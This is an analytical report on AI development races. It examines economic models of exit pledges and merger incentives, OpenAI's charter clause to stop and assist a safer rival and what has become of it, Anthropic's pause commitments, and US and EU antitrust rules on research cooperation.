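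Laboratory experiments suggest that commitment problems prevent agreements. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) found that conflict rose sharply when players could not commit to a deal and their relative power was about to change. Adding private information in that situation made no significant difference. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) found that bargaining failed more often when players had more future rounds to think about. Longer relationships often help people cooperate, but they also make a permanent loss of bargaining power more harmful.

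Paying early may help rivals agree. In an experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), conflict almost disappeared when fighting was expensive and the side gaining power made a large enough first offer. All three experiments were about dividing money, and none of the players had a secret to share or a laboratory to close. The experiments support the basic argument but cannot show how often it explains a failed technology deal.

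### Firms outside the deal

Two firms that agree on everything may still lose by merging if a third firm stays out. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) shows that a merger can reduce its members' joint profits. With three equal sellers in the illustrative market, each earns 400. If two merge, they earn 711 together instead of 800. The merged firm cuts its output to raise the price, but the outsider responds by producing more, and its profit rises from 400 to 711.

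In their example, a merger loses money unless at least 80% of the firms join. With ten firms, nine would have to merge. A merger of all the firms is always profitable, but each firm may prefer to stay out while the others merge. Cost savings can make a smaller merger profitable. The two merging firms above would gain if they could close a plant with fixed costs of more than 89. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) note in *Losses from Merger*, an earlier version of the study, that such savings may still be too small.

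The result depends on how the outsider responds, and a racing firm may respond differently from a seller. The table adds a third firm to the illustrative race and assumes that combining firms keep all their laboratories open.

| | Each firm, all separate | Two combined firms, together | The outsider | Each firm, all three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the same product | 400 | 711 | 711 | 533 |
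| Racing for a prize | 0.191 | 0.406 | 0.230 | 0.258 |

In the race, two firms gain by combining, because they were worth only 0.381 separately. When the combined firms slow down, the outsider slows down slightly too, since it has less reason to hurry. Unlike the seller, the outsider would also do better by joining than by staying out. But if the two firms closed one of their laboratories, they would lose by combining, because their position would be worth only 0.304. The merger paradox therefore applies more strongly to buying a rival to shut it down than to running two laboratories under one plan.

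Bargaining can also fail when everyone has full information, if one side could bring in outsiders. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao, in *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes*, consider an inventor whose technology is useless to a monopolist but would let new firms enter its market. The monopolist could buy the patent and shelve it, which in their example would preserve a profit of 1,600. Without a deal, the inventor would license two entrants for a total of 800 and the monopolist would earn 400. A deal would therefore give the inventor and the monopolist 400 more to divide.

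If the inventor bargains weakly and gets only a quarter of that gain, it ends up with 900. It does better by licensing one entrant before the talks begin. If the talks then failed, it would license three more and leave the monopolist with only 178. This stronger threat raises the inventor's total to about 956, but the companies' combined profit falls from 1,600 to 1,200. Buyers benefit because the price drops from 60 to 40.

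Tauman and colleagues see a partial parallel in single-serve coffee. Keurig, which held the patents on its coffee pods, sold four licences in 2001. Green Mountain Coffee Roasters, its first licensee, took full ownership of Keurig in 2006 and bought the other four licensees in 2009 and 2010. Buyouts like these may also attract new firms that hope to be bought too, as in Rasmusen's model.

Rivals can write an agreement that takes effect only if all of them sign. No firm can then profit by waiting for the others to stop racing first. But the last firm to sign can demand a larger share, and the agreement cannot bind firms that do not exist yet. The agreement also removes every competitor at once, so it carries the greatest risk of breaking antitrust law.

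## Does a promise to drop out when behind calm a race or speed it up?

A firm can make an exit pledge alone, as OpenAI did in 2018, so no rival can block it by refusing to sign, and the firm doesn't have to bargain over a price or reveal any secrets. But rivals may react to the pledge long before anyone has to keep it. If the laggard has promised to leave, the lead is worth more, and firms may spend more to get it.

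### When laggards quit anyway

An exit pledge changes nothing if the laggard would have quit without one. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when this happens in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). In their simplest case, research is profitable for one firm alone but loses money if two firms both keep going, and a firm's chance of success grows with its experience. A firm that starts later can never catch up in experience while the leader keeps working. The leader will therefore be first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival, and the laggard will then have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the laggard leaves at the start, however small the lead, even though it could have made the discovery first by luck.

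A firm that is behind stays in the race when it has some hope of overtaking the leader. If the research has two stages, it may finish the first stage early by luck and become the favourite. It may also catch up before the leader notices. In another example, each firm can take one or two steps towards the goal in each period, and it learns what its rival did only afterwards. A firm that is two steps behind quits. A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps at once, so the leader cannot safely slow down.

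Suppose the prize is 100 and the firms split it if they tie. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. One step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The laggard then quits 76% of the time, and the leader takes the single step only 40% of the time. As the delay in learning about a rival shrinks to zero, the laggard always quits.

Other models show a similar pattern. Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) showed that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about progress. In that model, the leader worked harder than the follower, and effort rose as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro found much the same in their two-stage race. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, people also tried hardest when they were tied and least when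 they were behind.

An exit pledge matters most in a close race, because the laggard would otherwise keep going. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a laggard that is not far behind stays in the race because it hopes to catch up with a risky move. If that move is a shortcut on safety, the laggard's exit could prevent an accident as well as save money.

### A race in two stages

The Tullock contest, in which a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, is a simple way to see how a pledge affects a race. Firms pay for their effort whether they win or lose. If the prize is 100, a firm that spends x against a rival that spends y expects to earn

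100x / (x + y) − x.

Each firm does best to spend 25, a quarter of the prize. At that point, one more unit of effort adds 1 to the firm's expected winnings. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes a more general version in which effort is more productive for some contestants than for others, which can represent a lead.

Suppose firms A and B compete in two stages. In the early stage, each firm's chance of taking the lead is its share of the two firms' total effort. In the late stage, they compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of the leader's effort counts triple.

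In the late stage, both firms spend 18.75, and the leader wins three times out of four. After subtracting that spending, the leader expects 56.25 and the laggard 6.25, so the laggard stays in. If staying also carried a fixed cost of more than 6.25, the laggard would quit with or without a pledge.

The lead is worth the difference between those two payoffs, which is 50. This makes the early stage a contest for 50, and each firm spends 12.5 on it. If the lead is worth v to one firm and w to the other, the first firm spends

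v²w / (v + w)²

and takes the lead with probability v/(v + w). This is the two-player case of a formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026).

| Who promises to leave if behind | Early effort | Late effort | Expected total effort | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 12.5 each | 18.75 each | 62.5 | 18.75 each |
| Both, for nothing | 25 each | 0 | 50 | 25 each |
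| Both, and the leader pays the laggard 25 | 12.5 each | 0 | 25 | 37.5 each |
| Only A, for nothing | A 13.2, B 22.0 | 18.75 each if A leads, otherwise 0 | 49.2 | A 7.9, B 42.9 |

If both firms promise to drop out without payment if they fall behind, they spend less in total but twice as much in the early stage. The leader gets the whole prize of 100 and the laggard gets nothing, so the lead is worth 100 instead of 50. Early spending rises even more if a lead would otherwise matter less. If the leader's late effort counted only 1.5 times as much as the laggard's, each firm would spend 5 early without the promises and 25 with them.

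Whether such a promise makes the race safer depends partly on when the danger arises. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk of catastrophe falls in the last 3 months. If the risk comes that late, more haste early on could be worth accepting to avoid close competition near the end. But haste also brings the dangerous stage forward, so less safety research will have been done by then. The two-stage example doesn't show which effect is larger, because it measures effort and not time or accidents.

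### Paying the laggard to leave

The payment of 25 keeps early effort at 12.5 because it preserves the original gap of 50 between leading and trailing. A smaller payment would raise early effort above its level without pledges, and a larger one would lower it. With a payment of 50, the leader and the trailing side would end up with the same amount, so neither would put any effort into getting ahead.

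Who pays also matters. If a government paid the laggard and the leader kept the whole prize, the payment would have to be 50 to hold early effort at 12.5.

Some proposals for AI would share the prize without requiring anyone to leave. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a promise to share very large profits from AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first. Gan considers the extreme case in which when a company finishes does not affect its chance of winning. Three AI companies then take 55 months instead of 18, and the assumed chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not data. In the two-stage example, a payment of 50 similarly removes the reason to hurry.

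### When only one firm makes the promise

If only A promises to drop out when behind, the lead is worth much more to B than to A. If B leads, A drops out and B gets the whole 100. If B falls behind, it can still continue and expect 6.25, so the lead is worth 93.75 to B. If A leads, it still has to beat B in the late stage, so the lead is worth only 56.25 to A.

B therefore raises its early effort from 12.5 to about 22, while A's rises only slightly, to 13.2. A's chance of leading falls from 50% to 37.5%, and its expected profit from 18.75 to 7.9. Total effort falls to about 49, but only because B usually takes the lead and A then drops out.

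Deciding whether to pledge is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms do better if both pledge than if neither does, but each does better by not pledging, whatever the other does. If B has pledged, A can expect 42.9 without a pledge and 25 with one. A profit-seeking firm would therefore make an unconditional pledge only if it got something else in return, such as easier recruitment or the trust of regulators.

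To make A as well off as it would be without the pledge, B would have to pay A about 13.6 when A drops out. That is more than twice the 6.25 that A gives up by dropping out, because the pledge also makes B race harder from the start.

### Would the laggard really leave?

A pledge without a reward is hard to believe, because a laggard that keeps it gives up 6.25. The temptation to break it may be greater in practice, since a company would also have to explain dropping out to its investors and staff. Even a promise that A secretly plans to break can harm A. If B fully believes the promise, B still spends 22 early on, and A can expect only about 11.9. A could come out ahead only if B stopped working after taking the lead, because A could then continue in secret and win the late stage while spending little.

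A payment makes the exit more believable. Once one firm has the lead, the laggard's exit raises the leader's expected profit from 56.25 to 100, a gain of 43.75. Any payment between 6.25 and 43.75 therefore makes both firms better off, even if neither promised anything beforehand. If they split the joint gain equally, the laggard gets 25. A public promise adds little when firms can make such a deal, but it matters more when hidden information, distrust or antitrust law prevents one.

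Vague wording weakens a pledge. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's charter does not define which projects would qualify or when a project would be close enough to success. Suppose the wording is so loose that A drops out only half the times it falls behind, and both firms know this. B then spends 17.6 early on, and A's expected profit is 12.7. A vague pledge reduces A's profit less than a firm one does, but B still spends more early on than it would if A had promised nothing.

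A pledge also gives the rival a reason to exaggerate its progress. If B is behind but convinces A that it is about to succeed, A may leave, and B's position rises from 6.25 to 100. A, in turn, has a reason to find that the pledge doesn't apply. If A judges for itself whether it must leave, it can decide that B is further from success than B claims, or that B's project is not safe enough to qualify.

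An independent inspector could settle these questions if both firms gave it access. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research, while it slows a race to artificial general intelligence during development, makes the final stage less stable. Secrecy is also a problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm improves its technology and when its rival can see the improvement. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

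### Safety in a race between AI teams

Information can also be harmful in the best-known formal model of safety in AI races, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

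A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, it does not care who wins and has no reason to take risks.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team itself causes a disaster. The two effects balance when

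s = μ / (en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. The table applies their formulas to a case where μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

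When everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team cuts safety only as far as it must to stop the next team from overtaking it, so it is less careful when the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims, to reduce the number of teams or the enmity between them.

The model does not include an exit pledge, and if one were added, the model would probably overstate its benefits. In the case with full information, the pledge would look very effective, because if every team but the leader left, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. But the model assigns capabilities at random, so no team can work harder to become the leader. It therefore leaves out the early effort that doubled in the two-stage example.

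Enmity also affects whether a team that falls behind would keep its promise to drop out. A team with low enmity loses little if a safe rival wins, so others have more reason to believe its promise. But such a team would take fewer risks anyway, so its promise may improve safety less than one from a team that badly wants to win.

### Promises to act safely

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study a different promise, in which developers stay in the race but agree to take precautions. In each round, two developers choose to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and is slower, and in the main example unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Whoever finishes first gets a large prize, but a developer that worked unsafely may lose everything in a disaster.

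With these numbers, the two developers do better together by working safely if the chance of disaster from unsafe work is above 33%. But unsafe work tends to spread unless the chance is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers take risks that leave both worse off.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to work safely. The promise binds them only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it faces a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty, but its partner is free to take risks too. In simulations, unsafe work becomes less common under many of the conditions where it leaves both developers worse off. When the risk is low, most developers refuse the promise and work fast, which is better for both under the model's assumptions. Some developers promise and then cheat if punishing them harms the punisher as much as it harms the cheat.

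These results come from a simulated population of 100 developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. A few AI companies in a single race have less chance to learn this way. No developer in the model promises to drop out, so the results are only indirect evidence about such promises.

Still, making the promise conditional would help in the two-stage example. Suppose A promises that, if B makes the same promise, A will leave when behind. A risks nothing, because if B refuses, both firms earn 18.75, as they would without any pledge. If B accepts, both can expect 25, so B should accept. This solves the prisoner's dilemma over whether to pledge, but the firms would still spend twice as much early on, and the firm that fell behind would still be tempted to stay. The firms would need a penalty larger than 6.25 to remove that temptation.

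### Slowing down now or leaving later

Rivals may react differently to a promise to slow down immediately than to a promise to drop out when behind. In Gan's model, each AI company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable, and a catastrophe caused by one company ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a basic value and the winner also gets a prize.

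In the two-stage example, when only one company promises to drop out if it falls behind, its rival speeds up because the promise makes the lead more valuable. Slowing down a little instead makes it easier for a rival to win, and in a race between two companies the rival always slows down a little in response. With three companies, the other two slow down if the prize is more than three times the basic value and speed up if it is less.

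In Gan's model, one company's restraint still achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. The three companies would maximise their joint profit by taking 69 months instead of 18. But they would not keep a voluntary promise to go that slowly, because each could gain by speeding up.

Gan's results also suggest that having fewer companies can slow a race. A race between two companies takes about 28 months, compared with 18 for three, and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 53% instead of 75%. But no company leaves partway through either race, and each company is assumed to have the same computing power in both. If a laggard instead gave its computing power and staff to the leader when it left, the leader could become faster.

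Fudenberg and Koh describe a race in which the leader pauses once its technology is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, while the laggard keeps racing. The danger in their model depends only on the most advanced technology, so the laggard adds no danger until it catches up. The laggard's exit would reduce the danger only if it led the leader to advance less or pause longer.

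## What did OpenAI's charter promise, and what has become of the promise?

OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no products to sell. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised in the charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Commentators call this the stop-and-assist, or sometimes merge-and-assist, clause.

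### Which rival would qualify?

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned", though it presumably meant a project that shared its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so a company with weak safeguards could qualify if it cared about safety. "Project" could include a government programme.

The two-year trigger was only an example, and it could refer either to a rival's chance of succeeding within two years or to its chance of doing so before OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a success rate of 0.696 a year, as in the illustrative race between two firms. The rival has a 75% chance of succeeding within two years, well above the threshold of one half, but only a 47% chance of doing so before OpenAI. Under the second reading, a rival that is level with OpenAI can never meet the trigger, however close both are to finishing.

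If the trigger is a rival's chance of success within two years, whether or not OpenAI succeeds first, OpenAI might have to help a rival that was behind it. A rival with a success rate of 0.4 a year has a 55% chance of succeeding within two years, even if OpenAI is working much faster. If two leading companies had both made the promise, each might have to stop and help the other. The stricter meaning, which counts only the chance that the rival succeeds first, fits the words "before we do" better. But it applies mainly when OpenAI is clearly behind, and a company in that position might quit without any pledge.

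### What would OpenAI have to do?

"Stop competing" could mean closing the whole business or only ending the research. OpenAI's stated concern in the charter was a race in the late stages of development, so the narrower meaning seems more natural. OpenAI would then stop training more advanced models but could go on selling ChatGPT. This would cost its investors less than closing, but a company that still sells AI models has a strong reason to keep improving them. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI, and may pursue AGI itself, so OpenAI's exit would not take all of its technology out of the race.

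The charter does not specify what assistance would include. Computing power might be the easiest to hand over, since OpenAI could let the rival use data centres reserved for OpenAI's own training, whereas researchers can refuse to move. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would be less useful to a rival that was already ahead, and sharing them would create another copy that could be stolen. Giving money would also be difficult, because much of what OpenAI could give depends on the value of its own shares, which would probably fall if it left the race. Safety researchers and test results might help most, because extra computing power could simply help the rival reach the dangerous stage sooner.

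OpenAI set no conditions on its promise beyond the two qualities that make a project eligible. A case-by-case agreement could add others, such as outside inspections, a slower schedule or a share of the benefits, but OpenAI has little to bargain with if it has already promised to stop. If it may instead keep racing until it likes the terms, the promise commits it to little more than negotiating.

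### Who would decide?

OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified and whether the trigger had been met. In 2018, the nonprofit's board made such decisions for the whole organisation. Since October 2025, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) has run the business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of this structure's first year, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

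The Foundation would lose a lot of money if it decided that OpenAI should leave the race. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the original restructuring plan, puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public needs caution.

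The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, but delaying a product is a much smaller step than giving up the race. OpenAI has not published the full extent of the committee's powers, so it is unclear whether the committee could order the company to help a rival.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

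OpenAI came closest to joining a rival during a leadership crisis. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A few days later, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded. Amodei declined both proposals.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified about the talks in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He did not know which side had made the first contact. He said the proposal was for the companies to merge and for Anthropic's leaders to take charge. He opposed it, but other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic then raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.

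A merger would have been an extreme form of assistance, but neither account suggests that the directors thought Anthropic was close to building AGI. They needed a new chief executive quickly. The crisis is better evidence about whether OpenAI could keep its promise, because a board that votes to help a rival cannot force its researchers to stay and do the work. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned five days after his dismissal.

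### What the attorneys general secured

The clause could have disappeared in the restructuring. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, did not commit the new company to adopting the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described an investigation lasting a year and a half and concessions meant to protect charitable assets and safety.

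One of those concessions requires the company to adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in Delaware's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain explains that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, and OpenAI did not put it there.

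The attorneys general are therefore the most likely enforcers. They can take legal action if OpenAI breaks the agreements or if the Foundation's directors neglect its mission. Their case would be fairly simple if OpenAI deleted the charter, but much harder if OpenAI kept it and decided that no rival qualified, because they would need to persuade a court that OpenAI had misapplied several undefined terms. A rival would probably have no claim of its own, since it is not a party to the agreements and gave nothing in exchange for the promise.

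Another concession might make the clause easier to carry out. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. The charter puts the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which is a good argument for treating a decision to stop competing as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security". If the decision is not a safety issue, the directors have to balance the mission against investors' losses. Stockholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote.

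Some forms of assistance would need further approval. The company cannot sell or merge material assets without the Foundation's written consent, and the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. These rules protect the public from a careless transfer, but they would also delay assistance. Whether antitrust law would allow OpenAI to keep the promise is a separate question.

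### The claim that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026, an essay argued that OpenAI should apply the clause immediately and surrender the race to Anthropic. According to Feedbagel's summary, *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, the essay describes Anthropic as a value-aligned, safety-conscious project because of its culture and its use of Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles.

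Altman's forecasts support part of this argument. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as expecting that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. In August 2026 he said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If AGI is that near and Anthropic is about as advanced as OpenAI, then Anthropic probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years.

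But Altman was predicting OpenAI's success, while the clause concerns a rival that gets close first. So the essay's conclusion follows only if the clause applies regardless of OpenAI's own progress. OpenAI could also deny that Anthropic shares its values, and no outside judge could overrule it. Careful readers could easily disagree about the clause, and the argument does not establish that OpenAI has broken its promise.

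### Did OpenAI repeal the clause?

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not include the promise to stop and assist. The blog post *Their principles* called the clause "gone". An article on index.vn treated the principles as a new version of the 2018 charter and described a complete reversal on competition.

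Both were wrong to treat the charter as replaced. Altman did not write that his principles repealed it, and in June the charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. Not For Private Gain found it there again in September and judged that OpenAI was complying with its duty to publish it. So OpenAI left the promise out of a newer text but did not withdraw it.

The omission may still indicate the company's priorities. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. It has given little public indication of how it now regards the older promise. But Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, so if OpenAI has privately abandoned the clause, it has broken that promise too.

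The new principles include a weaker form of cooperation. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could happen even while OpenAI was ahead, so in that respect it covers more than the charter's clause. But no specific condition triggers it, and OpenAI would not have to stop competing.

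### The statement of November 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as preferring an industry "in which many companies can succeed" to a race with a single winner. That preference is hard to reconcile with no longer competing against the leader, which would give the leader more power and customers less choice.

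Altman and Brockman propose to reduce the pressure to race in a different way, through shared limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability. These rules would apply to a company whether it was ahead or behind. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This second promise to stop depends on the technology's danger rather than on a rival's progress.

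The company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". It plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If every leading company did the same, using the same test text, outsiders would have a better idea of who was ahead. They would still have to decide what score would indicate that a company was close to AGI.

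### Was the promise worth anything?

The best case for the clause is that it makes OpenAI's purpose clearer. Not For Private Gain argues that the clause separates building AGI from making sure that somebody builds it safely, and that the mission may sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. Even if no court ever ordered OpenAI to stop competing, a director who wanted to work with a rival could cite the charter instead of justifying the idea from scratch, and an attorney general could use it to question a board that treated winning as its only goal.

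The clause does little to end a race, though, because OpenAI decides when it applies, faces no penalty for ignoring it and receives nothing for obeying it. Keeping the promise would also be harder now than in 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit with little to give up. Leaving the race now would disappoint investors, customers and thousands of employees.

OpenAI could easily have made the promise more credible by defining the trigger, naming an independent judge or publishing a model agreement. There is no public evidence that it has done any of these things in eight years. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

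A one-sided pledge can make a rival race harder, but only if the rival believes it. The charter's pledge was so vague that it probably did little to speed up OpenAI's competitors or to calm them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The usual argument for such a condition is that a company without a lead cannot slow the race by stopping, and may only help a less careful rival win.

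OpenAI's promise could work together with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's applies when it is behind and Anthropic's when it is ahead. If OpenAI left the race, Anthropic's lead might grow large enough for it to pause, which the stop-and-assist clause alone does not require of the leader. But another strong competitor, such as Google, could keep Anthropic's lead small even then.

Neither promise applies when the companies are almost level, because OpenAI is not clearly behind and Anthropic is not clearly ahead. This gap is a problem because, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes the greatest risks when the next team is close. Each company also judges its own position. OpenAI can escape its promise by claiming to lead, which it already has a commercial reason to do. Anthropic would have to claim that its lead was small, which is more awkward to tell customers.

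Anthropic has since shown that it will accept some delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race. Amodei argued that voluntary measures by individual companies were not enough and that only a law could make them all comply.

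## Which agreements to share or slow research does antitrust law forbid?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only when at least two parties agree, so a company that delays its own research, as Anthropic did in November, does not break it. A court can infer an agreement from meetings, messages and matching behaviour, even if the parties signed nothing.

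Read literally, Section 1 would ban almost every contract, since any contract limits what its parties can do. The Supreme Court has therefore held since 1911 that Section 1 bans only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain types of agreement without proof of harm, and the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists these types as price fixing, bid rigging, dividing markets and restricting output. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals risk up to ten years in prison.

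Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court also chose for pay-for-delay settlements in Actavis. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a new product or lower costs. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The choice between the two rules often decides the case, because few plaintiffs get past the first step. The law professor Michael Carrier found that courts dismissed 97% of rule-of-reason cases decided between 1999 and 2009 because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition.

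A restriction that would be illegal per se on its own may escape the per se rule if it is part of a useful joint project. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, which dates from an 1898 appeals court decision, the restriction must serve the project and be reasonably necessary to it. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that the restriction must not be the agreement's main purpose. Suppose two firms open a joint laboratory and each promises not to use the other's secrets in a competing project. The promise is probably ancillary, because neither firm might share anything without it. If the firms opened no laboratory and only promised not to compete in research, the promise would have no joint project to support.

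### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition by their "object" or their effect. An agreement restricts competition by object if experience shows that its type is nearly always harmful, and the authorities then need not prove its effects. Article 101 lists agreements to limit or control technical development among its examples, so European law explicitly covers agreements to slow research, while American courts have to fit them into a broader category.

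European companies can also defend any kind of agreement, at least in principle. To qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3), they must show that:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction is indispensable to achieving it; and
- the companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

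In the joint venture example, firms that set their research budgets together would meet the condition on consumers when the spillover was high, because the price fell, but not when it was low, because the price rose.

| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing research results | Rule of reason; usually lawful if the firms leave out prices and launch plans | Usually lawful, with the same caution about commercial secrets |
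| Setting research budgets together | Rule of reason within a real joint project; possibly illegal per se without one | Often exempt within a real joint project; risky without one |
| Agreeing not to improve a product | Probably illegal per se, though few courts have ruled on it | Illegal by object, with little chance of an exemption |

The American answer in the last row depends on what counts as output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a limit on the quality or pace of production as an output restriction. This makes economic sense, since buyers who wait two years for a better product are worse off even if the factory still makes as many units of the old one.

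Antitrust law is least restrictive about sharing research results. But in the model of Kamien and colleagues, firms that share results usually benefit buyers more if they also set their research budgets together, which would raise greater antitrust concerns.

### The American cooperative research statute

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026). The act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. The act covers theoretical work, experiments, building and testing prototypes, exchanging research information and running shared facilities.

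The partners can also limit the damages they would owe if they lost an antitrust lawsuit. In the United States, a winning private plaintiff normally collects three times its loss. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, with interest and legal costs. A venture that overcharged its customers by $50 million would then owe them about $50 million instead of $150 million. The notice must name the partners and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a summary. The limit applies only to activities the notice describes.

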